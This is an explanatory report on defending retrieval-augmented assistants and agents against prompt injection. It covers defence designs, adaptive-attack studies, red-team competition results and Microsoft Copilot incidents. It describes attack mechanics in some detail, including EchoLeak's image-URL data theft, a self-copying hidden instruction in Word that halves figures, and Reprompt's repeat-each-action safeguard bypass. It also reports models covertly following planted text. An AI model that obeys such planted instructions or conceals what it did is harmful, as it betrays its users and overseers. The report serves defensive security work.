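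To repair this, Zhang and colleagues add a passage with the correct answer to the store and mark it as the latest information. They prompt the model to prioritise marked passages, and accuracy rises to between 96% and 100%. A high score is unsurprising, since the operator supplies the answers to the test questions. An attacker who learned the mark could also copy it into a planted passage, so the system would have to reject any outside document that contained it.

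RAGForensics can't trace untargeted attacks, where planted texts cause varying wrong answers. The vague answers that DEJA produces could be similarly hard to trace, because the customer may have no specific false statement to report.

False reports are another risk. The judging model has instructions to ignore whether the reported answer is true, so it would flag genuine passages if someone reported a correct answer as wrong. A customer could report the five-working-day rule and get the help article removed. RAGForensics checks for mistaken reports by asking the question again after the removal to see whether the answer changes. In this case the answer probably would change, which would seem to confirm an attack. The help desk should therefore have an employee review each report before deleting anything.

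### Labels that follow the data

Tracing begins after someone has received a bad answer. Information-flow control instead gives each piece of data a label and checks the labels before the system acts. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, an integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label limits who may see it. A value computed from several inputs takes the more restrictive label, so

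trusted + untrusted → untrusted.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies this to agents. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the total on a supplier's invoice and email it to her accountant, but the supplier has hidden an instruction in the invoice to send her bank records to an outside address.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL would divide the work. A "privileged" model receives the user's request but not the invoice, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and calls the tools. In this case, the plan could have four steps.

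| Step | Result | Source recorded by the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Open the invoice | The full text, including the planted instruction | The supplier |
| Extract the total | An amount | The supplier |
| Look up the accountant | An email address | The user's contacts |
| Send the email | A request to send the amount to that address | A policy checks both sources and the permitted readers |

A second, "quarantined" model reads the invoice to extract the total. It has no access to tools, so if it follows the planted instruction, it can't open the bank records or add a step to the plan, and can only return a wrong total.

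The planted instruction would have more influence if the user had asked the assistant to send the total to the address on the invoice. The address would then be untrusted data, and an attacker could choose the recipient without changing the plan. Because the address keeps its untrusted label, a policy can block the email before the interpreter sends it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which also keeps selected information away from the model that plans the task. FIDES updates labels as the agent works, a technique called dynamic taint tracking. In the invoice example, it could hide the text from the planner, record that the total came from an untrusted document, and check that label before an action that used the total.

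*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. FIDES completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely, and its designers describe the loss of usefulness compared with unprotected systems as modest.

These designs suit tasks that the agent can plan before reading untrusted text. If the user asks the agent to do whatever the supplier's letter requires, the plan has to depend on the letter. The system must then either refuse or let untrusted text determine the actions, perhaps with the user's approval for each one.

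They also offer less protection when a customer asks an ordinary question about refunds, because the only action is to show the customer an answer, which has to draw on retrieved text.

### Keeping documents away from the model that answers

Cordon-MAS tries to apply information-flow control to this problem. Yu and colleagues divide the work among four agents, so that the one that writes the answer never reads a retrieved document:

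- An extractor turns each document into short factual claims.
- An auditor compares the claims from different documents and rejects risky ones.
- A gate decides whether the remaining claims are sufficient and consistent.
- A synthesiser writes the answer from the approved claims.

The extraction stage should remove a planted command because it isn't a factual claim. The extractor still has to read the command, so this protection depends on how reliably the extractor sticks to its task. A false deadline is a factual claim, so the auditor has to catch it.

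The auditor gives each claim *c* a risk score,

R(c) = I(c) × (1 − S(c)),

where I is how much the answer changes without the claim, and S is the share of claims on the same subject from other documents that agree with it. It rejects claims that score above 0.65.

Suppose five documents each give a refund deadline, and every claim has an influence of 0.8. If one document is planted, no other document agrees with it, so R = 0.8 and the auditor rejects its claim. If four are planted with the same false deadline, each false claim matches three of the other four documents, so its R falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2 and it passes. The one true claim now has R = 0.8, so the auditor rejects it. A true but unusual fact can fail in the same way without any attack.

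In the tests with one planted document, Cordon-MAS reduced the average attack success rate from 27.5% to 2.1%, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG. The auditor accounted for most of this reduction. In a separate test of the components, removing the auditor raised the average rate from 6% to 41%.

Instructing a single model to look for contradictions was less effective than Cordon-MAS. On two of the collections, the instruction reduced the attack success rate from 34% to 24%, while Cordon-MAS reduced it to zero. Yu and colleagues found cases where the model identified a contradiction while reasoning but still endorsed the false claim.

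Cordon-MAS achieved this security but refused many questions. Without an attack, it answered only 60% of questions, and 40% on HotpotQA, where answers often require facts from two documents. Of the answers it gave, 78% to 86% were correct. It correctly answered about 49% of all questions, including those it refused, compared with 53% for the undefended system. The undefended system answered the other 47% incorrectly, so Cordon-MAS made far fewer errors while giving slightly fewer correct answers. It also took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much.

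Attacks with several planted documents were much more successful. When the documents supported each other, 70.3% of the false claims got past the auditor. Attacks with five CorruptRAG texts per question succeeded 26% of the time on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, even after Yu and colleagues added a check on whether claims were plausible. The main results are uncertain because they are based on about 50 questions per collection. On SciFact, the success rate was 2.0% in one sample and 26.5% in another.

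### A known source can still be wrong

Yu and colleagues conclude that a system needs evidence from outside the retrieved documents, such as information about their authors, a verified database or digital signatures. For example, if the system knows that one account planted four tickets that support each other, it can count them as one source. An attacker could open more accounts, but the system could also not count customers' tickets as evidence about refund rules.

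A digital signature proves that the holder of a key approved a text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true. For example, the finance team could sign an article that gives an outdated deadline.

Trusted documents can also contain text from untrusted sources. Suppose an employee writes a help article and copies the 24-hour deadline from a planted ticket. The store correctly records the employee as the author, but the false deadline came from the attacker. The system can keep the ticket's label on that sentence if the article cites the ticket, but it can't trace the deadline to the ticket if the employee retypes it without a source.

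Copying can also make agreement misleading. Ten web pages that repeat one blogger's mistake count as ten votes in RobustRAG but are only one independent source. Recording where text came from can correct the count if the system knows about the copying. Someone still has to check the refund deadline against the company's policy.

### What these defences do about malicious users

Most of these methods assume that the attacker controls documents and that the user is honest. RobustRAG pairs the user's message with a different passage in each prompt. If the message contains an attack, all ten answers can be wrong and still agree with each other. The same would happen with the suffix that PIDP-Attack adds to an honest user's message.

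RAGDefender examines only retrieved passages, and Kim and colleagues treat changes to the prompt as a separate kind of attack. Cordon-MAS likewise protects the answer from planted documents, but its auditor has no rule for deciding whether a customer may ask for another person's details.

CaMeL trusts the user's request, so the privileged model may write a plan that carries out a malicious request, but the interpreter's policies still apply. If a customer asks for another customer's bank statement, a label listing its permitted readers can stop the assistant from sending it, however he words the request. This works only if the company has labelled the statement and written the right policy. A reader label may not stop the assistant from promising him a refund he isn't owed, because the promise may not involve any protected data.

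## Red-team competitions and adaptive attacks

Most of the attack success rates reported so far come from attacks that researchers chose before they tested the defence. An attacker at the help desk can instead plant a ticket, ask the question that retrieves it, and rewrite the ticket if the assistant ignores it. Security researchers call an attack adaptive if its author has tuned it against the defence in use.

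### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

A fixed test runs a defence D against a set A of known attacks and reports the average success rate,

ASR(A) = (1/|A|) Σ s(a, D), summed over the attacks a in A,

where s(a, D) is the chance that attack a succeeds. An attacker who can keep trying is interested in the best text he can find,

max s(a, D), over all texts a that he is able to try.

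If an attacker can also try the known attacks, the success rate of his best attack is at least as high as the average across the known ones, and it can be much higher. Suppose a detector always blocks 99 of 100 known attack texts and always misses the other. A fixed test that uses each text equally gives an attack success rate of 1%, but an attacker who finds the missed text can get past the detector every time.

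Developers also train and tune defences on known attacks, so good results on similar attacks are unsurprising. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such results are especially misleading in security, because real attackers look for attacks that the developers' examples left out. They add that an adaptive test can show that a defence is broken but can't prove it secure, since a better attacker might still get through.

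### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. In the automated attacks, a program proposed texts, observed the results and revised its next attempts. More than 500 people also attacked some of the same defences by hand in an online red-teaming competition.

The table covers six of the defences against prompt injection. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. StruQ's fixed rate comes from its own evaluation with hand-written attacks, and the two detectors' fixed rates come from the AutoDojo agent tasks described earlier.

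| Defence | Type | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Below 2% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | Filtering | 0–15% | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | 0–18.5% | 71% |

Two more detectors, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, also let through over 90% of adaptive attacks. PIGuard did best, though the AutoDojo tests suggest that some of its resistance may come from flagging too much.

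Two other defences, DataSentinel and MELON, depend on a check that is supposed to be hidden from the attacker. The attack on DataSentinel succeeded in every case. Against MELON, the program succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it.

The remaining two defences target jailbreaks, which normally come from the user. RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt, failed against 98% of attacks, and Circuit Breakers, a training method, failed against all of them. Defences for the user channel were therefore no more effective than those for documents.

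The tests favoured the attacker in some ways. After each attempt, the program that attacked the detectors received the detector's confidence score, which a help desk would not reveal. Nasr and colleagues also allowed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. CaMeL and Cordon-MAS keep documents away from the model that plans or answers. None of the 12 defences tested does this, so the results don't show how those designs would perform.

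### An email contest with a retrieval step

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Each submission was an email to a user whose assistant could read the mailbox and send messages. A submission succeeded if the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address and no detector flagged the email. At two of the four levels, the assistant first had to retrieve the planted email.

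The organisers tested spotlighting, Microsoft's Prompt Shield, a language model acting as a judge, and TaskTracker, which examines a model's internal activity for signs that it has switched tasks. They also tested all four together. The assistant ran on either GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3, an open model from Microsoft. Participants knew how the defences worked, and after each submission they learned which steps had succeeded.

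In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions (under 1%) completed every step. Another 21,400 made the assistant send the right message, but a detector flagged them, so the detectors stopped about 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The assistant used its sending tool after 4% of the emails that escaped detection, compared with 19% of the detected ones. Some participants sent harmless emails to probe the defences, which may account for part of that difference.

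The figure of under 1% is a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker, because participants submitted hundreds of variations and needed only one to work. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also measured the share of teams that eventually succeeded, out of those that tried. At Level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams got past Prompt Shield, 53% spotlighting, 44% TaskTracker and 32% the judge. Only 17% got past all four together.

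The next table shows how many submissions the successful teams made, on average, before their first success in the first phase.

| Level | Emails the assistant read | Prompt Shield | TaskTracker | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two latest | 157 | 224 | 677 |
| 2 | The ten latest | 49 | 129 | 225 |
| 3 | The ten most relevant to a question about a project | 46 | 86 | 518 |
| 4 | The ten most relevant to a question about a budget | 55 | 165 | 535 |

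At Levels 1 and 2 the assistant always read the planted email, while at Levels 3 and 4 it had to retrieve it. Level 4 also required the attacker to extract a figure from another email. Yet Level 1 took the most attempts against all three detectors. The averages vary enormously between teams, and some teams may have practised on Level 1 before moving on, but retrieval doesn't appear to have been much of an obstacle. Participants knew the topic of the user's question and could write an email about it, which is harder for an attacker who has to guess the question.

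For the second phase, the organisers improved the detectors, removed special tokens from the emails, and blocked close copies of earlier successful attacks. No team then beat the full combination of defences with GPT-4o-mini, though this phase used only Levels 1 and 2. The organisers changed so much at once that they can't say which change mattered most. The attacks had also improved. Among emails that triggered the sending tool, the original version of Prompt Shield caught 60.4% of those from the first phase but only 42.5% of those from the second.

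The full combination of detectors would disrupt ordinary use, since it wrongly flagged 10% of 1,000 genuine emails from the Enron archive. If errors were independent from one email to the next, an assistant that read ten such emails would have at least one wrongly flagged about 65% of the time.

The contest also produced a better fixed test than most. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed its attacks unchanged on models that were not in the contest. The attack success rate was 32% against Meta-SecAlign, compared with less than 5% on earlier benchmarks. It was 22.8% against GPT-5, even though the application had labelled the emails as tool messages.

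### Direct and indirect attacks in one competition

LLMail-Inject tested only planted emails. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger competition in which participants could attack through either user messages or retrieved content. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their deployment rules, across 44 scenarios and 22 models.

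| What the attacker wanted | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| A goal that overrides the agent's rules | 7.0% | Not tested |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones overall, and more often in every category that has both. The mix of goals participants pursued through each channel makes almost no difference, since weighting the three shared categories equally gives average success rates of 5.6% for direct attacks and 27.5% for indirect ones. Scoring is also unlikely to explain the gap, because the organisers used an automated judge with human review on appeal for both channels.

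The categories are broad, though. One prohibited action was buying a gun for a user the agent knew to be 14, and another was changing file permissions across a system because of a planted log entry. A model has good reason to refuse to buy the gun no matter who asks, while the permission change could pass for routine maintenance. If scenarios with less obvious harm attracted more indirect attacks, the gap would partly reflect the goals after all.

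Effort is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap between the channels. Participants chose their own targets, and the prizes rewarded both speed and the number of successes, so anyone who found a planted text that worked had a reason to reuse it. The attacker's skill can also matter a great deal, even when nothing else changes. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack the company's other models. Using planted text in a copy of a later competition's scenarios, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, more than six times the 13% that human participants had achieved with planted text. These figures count scenarios broken, not sessions, but they suggest that better attackers could produce a gap as wide as the one between the channels.

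The competition is therefore good evidence that planted text was the more successful route in practice, but weaker evidence that models resist attacks from users better than attacks in documents. To test the second claim, researchers would have to fix one harmful action, randomly assign attackers to a channel, and give everyone the same number of attempts.

### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan, the security company that ran the 2025 competition, followed it with one on indirect attacks alone. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

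The two competitions calculated success rates differently, so the drop from 27.1% to 3.2% in a year does not show how much models improved. The 2025 rates are shares of user sessions, and a session could apparently contain several attempts. The roughly 62,000 successes in that competition amount to 3.4% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% of its sessions. If the same ratio held for indirect attacks, 27.1% of sessions would be about 7% of attempts.

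The 2026 competition also had a stricter definition of success. In 34 of its 41 scenarios, the agent's final answer had to meet further conditions, which always included hiding the attack from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the other conditions. Halving 7% gives 3.5%, close to the 2026 result. This is a rough calculation, and the competitions used different models and scenarios, but differences in counting and scoring could explain nearly all of the apparent improvement.

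Hiding the attack is a sensible condition for a help desk, where the customer sees only the assistant's reply. In other respects, the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants could read the conversation before writing the planted text, they knew exactly which action to aim for, and the agent always read the text. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn.

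A model with a low average attack success rate can also have weak points. At least one attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition. Dziemian and colleagues took a sample of the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44% to 81% worked, depending on the model. An attacker who doesn't know which model a help desk uses could therefore start with attacks that work on a highly resistant one.

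### What developers report for each channel

OpenAI now publishes separate results for direct and indirect attacks. The first four rows of the table show results from tests with OpenAI's own automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports those for its successor.

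The other rows use attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The results on the first set come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Attack | Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | Average for one attempt | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | Average for one attempt | 3.77% |
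| GPT-6 Astra | Direct | Average for one attempt | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect | Average for one attempt | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect, first Gray Swan set | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect, first Gray Swan set | Up to 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect, second Gray Swan set | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect, second Gray Swan set | Up to 15 | 27.0% |

Indirect attacks again succeeded more often, about 75 times as often for Sol and about 21 times as often for Astra. But OpenAI used different scenarios for the two channels, so the comparison has the same weakness as the 2025 competition. OpenAI also trained both models against the same automated attacker that it later used to test them.

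Here too, a low average can hide a weakness to one type of attack. Direct attacks on Sol succeed 0.05% of the time on average, but one class of them used to succeed more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says only that the rate is now below 10%.

The Gray Swan results give a more independent check, but they can't be used to rank the models. Sol scored 20.0% on one set and 27.0% on the other with the same number of attempts, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5%, which come from different sets, are not directly comparable. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the first set had 1,130 attacks and the second 1,810. Both sets are fixed. Dziemian and colleagues gave developers the attacks on their own models to help make the models more robust, and a developer that trained on them would probably do better on a test drawn from the same competition. All the figures in the table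 are for commands, not false statements.

The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of model. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be

1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%.

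The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because the model resists some scenarios consistently and is weak in others. Repeated attempts help an attacker most where the model is already weak, so the average may be a poor guide to any one application.

Attack success also depends on the kind of agent. VentureBeat reports, from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 5 browser agents later had a 0% attack success rate across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

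Failed attacks are reassuring only if the attackers were skilled. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts to hijack an AI assistant had failed. He thought training had made such attacks much harder, but that a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. He would not recommend a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. At the help desk, that would be a reason not to let the assistant pay refunds without an employee's approval, however well its model scores in such tests.

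## Incidents and measurements from deployed systems

Security researchers also attack deployed assistants, report their findings to the vendor, and usually publish them once the vendor has had time to respond. The cases here all concern Microsoft's Copilot assistants, so they don't show whether other vendors do better or worse. In each case, the product either lost the information about who wrote a text or had it and didn't use it.

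### An outside email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, files, internal sites and chat history. Only employees can type to it, but anyone can send an employee an email. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of the company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could use such an email to steal information from Copilot's prompt. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack worked:

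1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions in ordinary text.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in its prompt, and includes it in the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker's server.

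"Zero-click" means that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link. The attack still depends on the employee asking a question that retrieves the email, so Aim Labs looked for ways to make one email match many questions. It considered repeating the instructions with random changes to the characters. Under one of OpenAI's embedding models, such changes could lower a text's similarity to the original to 0.7, so the copies would match different queries. But Aim Labs didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it instead wrote a long email divided into sections. Each section had a heading that presented it as a guide to a common staff matter, such as leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. Copilot retrieved this email when asked about various topics.

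Three of Microsoft's checks examined some part of the attack, and all three let it through.

| Check | What it examined | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | The email | The instructions seemed to address the employee and never mentioned an AI assistant |
| Link removal | Copilot's answer | The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but not an alternative one |
| Browser's list of permitted sites | The address of the image | The list allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch the attacker's address for the browser |

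The email also included an instruction not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study by academics who were not involved in the discovery, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

The classifier failed because emails often contain requests to colleagues, and a detector that blocked them all would block much of the mailbox. Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation gets the model to use data from inside it. Copilot had the employee's access to internal files, and the email let its author use that access. The email's origin was therefore better evidence of whether to trust it than its wording.

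Reddy and Gujral argue that a hard separation between trusted and untrusted content could have blocked EchoLeak. One method they suggest is tagging external text, but like spotlighting, this depends on the model following the tags. Keeping external emails out of any prompt that contains internal files would be a hard separation, but Copilot could then not compare a supplier's emailed offer with the company's budget.

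Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and told customers they didn't need to do anything. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

EchoLeak was a demonstration, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, saw it as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. In the earlier attacks he describes, the victim had to click a link to send the data out, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

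Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's page on a later Copilot flaw, points out that Microsoft 365 Copilot has the first two by default. Blocking outbound data can stop a theft even if the model follows the planted instructions, but a planted email can still make the model's answer false.

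### A fix that needs to know who sent the email

In 2026, Outlook's version of Copilot followed instructions hidden in external emails. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes three such attacks by Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist. The first changed meeting times in a daily summary. The second inserted internal material into replies addressed to the attacker. The third included a forged tool result, which led Copilot to report that the organisation was under cyberattack. The first and third caused harm inside the organisation without sending any data out.

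Microsoft's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory from 14 July, rates the flaw as moderate and lists no known exploitation. Microsoft's protection isolates untrusted content and processes it safely before passing it to Copilot. It can identify that content only after an administrator enables Outlook's external sender tagging, even though each email already carries its sender's address.

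Microsoft has also added a stricter option. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from referring to, summarising or drawing on email from outside the organisation. The rule compares the sender's domain with a list of the organisation's own domains, so it works without analysing the email's wording. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) gives June 2026 for the public preview and June 2027 for general release.

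The EchoLeak email would have failed this test regardless of its wording. But the rule also excludes harmless external email. At the help desk, it would remove nearly everything customers send to the shared support inbox, which the assistant is partly there to read. The rule also identifies only the sender's organisation, not who wrote each sentence, so a customer's email forwarded by an employee would presumably pass because it comes from an internal address.

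### An outside file that becomes an internal document

*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot for Word that makes an outsider's text appear to be an employee's work. The attacker hides instructions in a document, perhaps a market analysis. When an employee uses Copilot to draft a report from that document, Copilot follows the instructions, falsifies the report and copies the instructions into it. The employee then saves and shares the report under their own name. If a colleague uses Copilot to draft another report from it, the same thing happens, even if the original file is gone.

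In the demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report and added the instructions at the end in small white text, without telling the user about either change. The Hacker News reports that Måløy then attached only this infected report to a new drafting session, and that Copilot halved the next quarter's figures and copied the instructions again. The attack spreads only when someone uses Copilot with an infected file.

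The employee doesn't have to choose the malicious file, because Copilot can search a user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant sources. In one test, it found and included the planted market analysis, which was outside the folder that held the other sources. Like the extraction tools described earlier, Word removes colour and font size before it sends text to the model, so the model received the white letters as ordinary text.

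It isn't clear whether any check examined the planted text. Microsoft describes classifiers that help block injected instructions but says they may not be available in every Copilot scenario. It also offers inspection of incoming email, which wouldn't cover a report that a colleague shares through OneDrive. According to The Hacker News, neither Microsoft nor Måløy has said whether either check detects this text.

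The text's author gained the employee's authority to edit the report, which Copilot used to copy the instructions into it, and then the trust that colleagues place in an internal document. A rule against files from outside the company would exclude the market analysis but not the infected report.

The report could instead inherit an "untrusted" label from the market analysis, as in the information-flow systems described earlier. The difficulty is that such labels spread quickly. Suppose every new document draws on five randomly chosen sources, 10% of which come from outside, and a document counts as untrusted if any of its sources does. The untrusted share of the new documents would be

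1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

If the next set of documents draws only on these, the share rises to

1 − 0.59^5 ≈ 93%.

After two rounds, barring Copilot from using untrusted documents would leave it with little to read. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* describes Måløy's less restrictive suggestion, that each generated document carry a record of its sources and the model's edits. This wouldn't prevent an injection, but once someone found one infected report, the company could trace it back to the market analysis and find other reports based on that analysis.

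### Microsoft's fixes and the researcher's objection

Måløy reported the Word flaw on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. The first fix, a new editing feature released on 3 April, blocked his original wording. On 9 April he got the attack to work again with a different task, manipulating financial figures. The second fix, on 14 July, replaced the underlying model with GPT-5.5. The next day he reproduced the whole chain with the newer GPT-5.6. He published on 28 July, after 144 days and two extensions, but withheld the full text of the attack.

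In a statement quoted by TechRadar, Microsoft said, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher." It added that it uses several layers of safeguards and keeps improving them, but gave no date for a complete fix.

Måløy disputes that the problem is solved. In a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026), he says Microsoft's fixes blocked the specific texts he had submitted, but altered versions still completed the attack with every fix in place. Both accounts could be true if "the findings" means only those texts. But Måløy says his original report also described the broader weakness, in which instructions in a source document can influence Copilot and copy themselves into new documents. On his evidence, Microsoft had not fixed that weakness by 28 July. Outsiders can't easily repeat his test without the withheld text, though Microsoft's confirmation makes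 the basic behaviour hard to doubt. The demonstration doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

Måløy doubts that a better detector would solve the problem. A model has to read a text to judge whether it is malicious, so, in his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reports that he has the same objection to using a second model to check the first.

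The objection is strong against detectors that are themselves language models, but it doesn't apply to checks that never interpret the text. An ordinary program can compare the colour of the letters with the background, or look up who created a file, and the wording of the text can't change the result. A colour check would have caught the white text in the demonstration, though an attacker could then hide the text another way or leave it visible. In a June post about AI memory, quoted by The Hacker News, Microsoft made the related point that deterministic systems should control access to memory because prompting alone is not a reliable boundary.

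For now, Måløy advises users to review source documents before giving them to Copilot and to check what it produces. Reviewing the documents does little against white text, which a reader won't notice. Comparing the finished report's figures with the originals would reveal that Copilot had halved them, but this uses up some of the time Copilot saves.

### A link that writes the user's message

The Outlook and Word attacks used content that Copilot read for someone else. *Reprompt* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes an attack that began in the user channel, although the user didn't write the message. An attacker could email a victim a link to Microsoft's real website with instructions in it, and Copilot Personal, the consumer version, would run them after a single click.

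Copilot had a safeguard against leaking data, but it applied only to the first request, so the attacker's message told Copilot to carry out every action twice. The message also told Copilot to keep fetching and following instructions from the attacker's server, which could base each new question on the previous answer. The Hacker News quotes Varonis as saying that nobody could tell from the first message what data the attacker was taking.

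In the researchers' test, the attack extracted the target's name, location and details of events from their Copilot chat history. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the attack continued after the target closed the chat. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published its findings in January 2026, and the flaw didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

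Reprompt worked partly because the application presented the link's text to the model as the user's message. Even a model that followed the ranking of roles perfectly would have given that text the user's authority. The text included an instruction to obey whatever the attacker's server returned, which extended the user's authority to the server. The Hacker News attributes Reprompt to the model's inability to distinguish instructions that a user enters from instructions that arrive in a request, but that inability explains only part of the attack.

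The application could prevent this, because it can detect that the text came from a link. It could show the text to the user and wait for them to send it, or treat the text as untrusted and block Copilot's access to private data while it answers. The first option depends on people reading what they send. The second would make many legitimate links less useful, but it doesn't assume that the user wrote the text.

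Varonis later found two more attacks that used links. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes one from June that affected Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. The attack combined text from a link with two older kinds of web flaw, and one click could expose emails, meeting details, login codes and private company files. The basic mistake was the same as in Reprompt, but this attack gave the link's author access to an organisation's documents.

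The other attack, CoSnitch, also affected the consumer version. Breached.Company reports that Copilot ran the link's text as soon as the page loaded, without asking for confirmation, and that the attacker could then take data from the victim's connected Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar accounts. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. Attackers could therefore still use links to exploit Copilot for about seven months after the public learned of Reprompt.

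### Why the cases give no attack rate

| Case | Who wrote the text, and how it arrived | What the author gained | Fix | Known abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Outsider, by retrieved email | The employee's access to internal data | On Microsoft's servers, May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| Outlook | Outsider, by email | Influence over summaries and replies | July 2026, but customers must enable tagging | None listed |
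| Word | Outsider, then copied by Copilot into internal files | The right to alter reports, and colleagues' trust | Two partial fixes by July 2026 | None reported |
| Reprompt | Outsider, by a link that filled in the user's message | The user's access to chat history and personal details | By January 2026 | Researchers' demonstration |
| CoSnitch | Outsider, by a similar link | The user's access to connected accounts | August 2026 | No evidence |

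Someone may have used these attacks even where the last column shows no known abuse. In EchoLeak, Copilot hid the email that had caused the leak, so a victim would have had little to report. Microsoft can search its own systems for traces, but outsiders can't check how thorough a search was. It is also possible that nobody used these attacks, because criminals had easier ways to steal the same data.

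The expected number of successful attacks through a channel is

attempts × share that gets past the defences.

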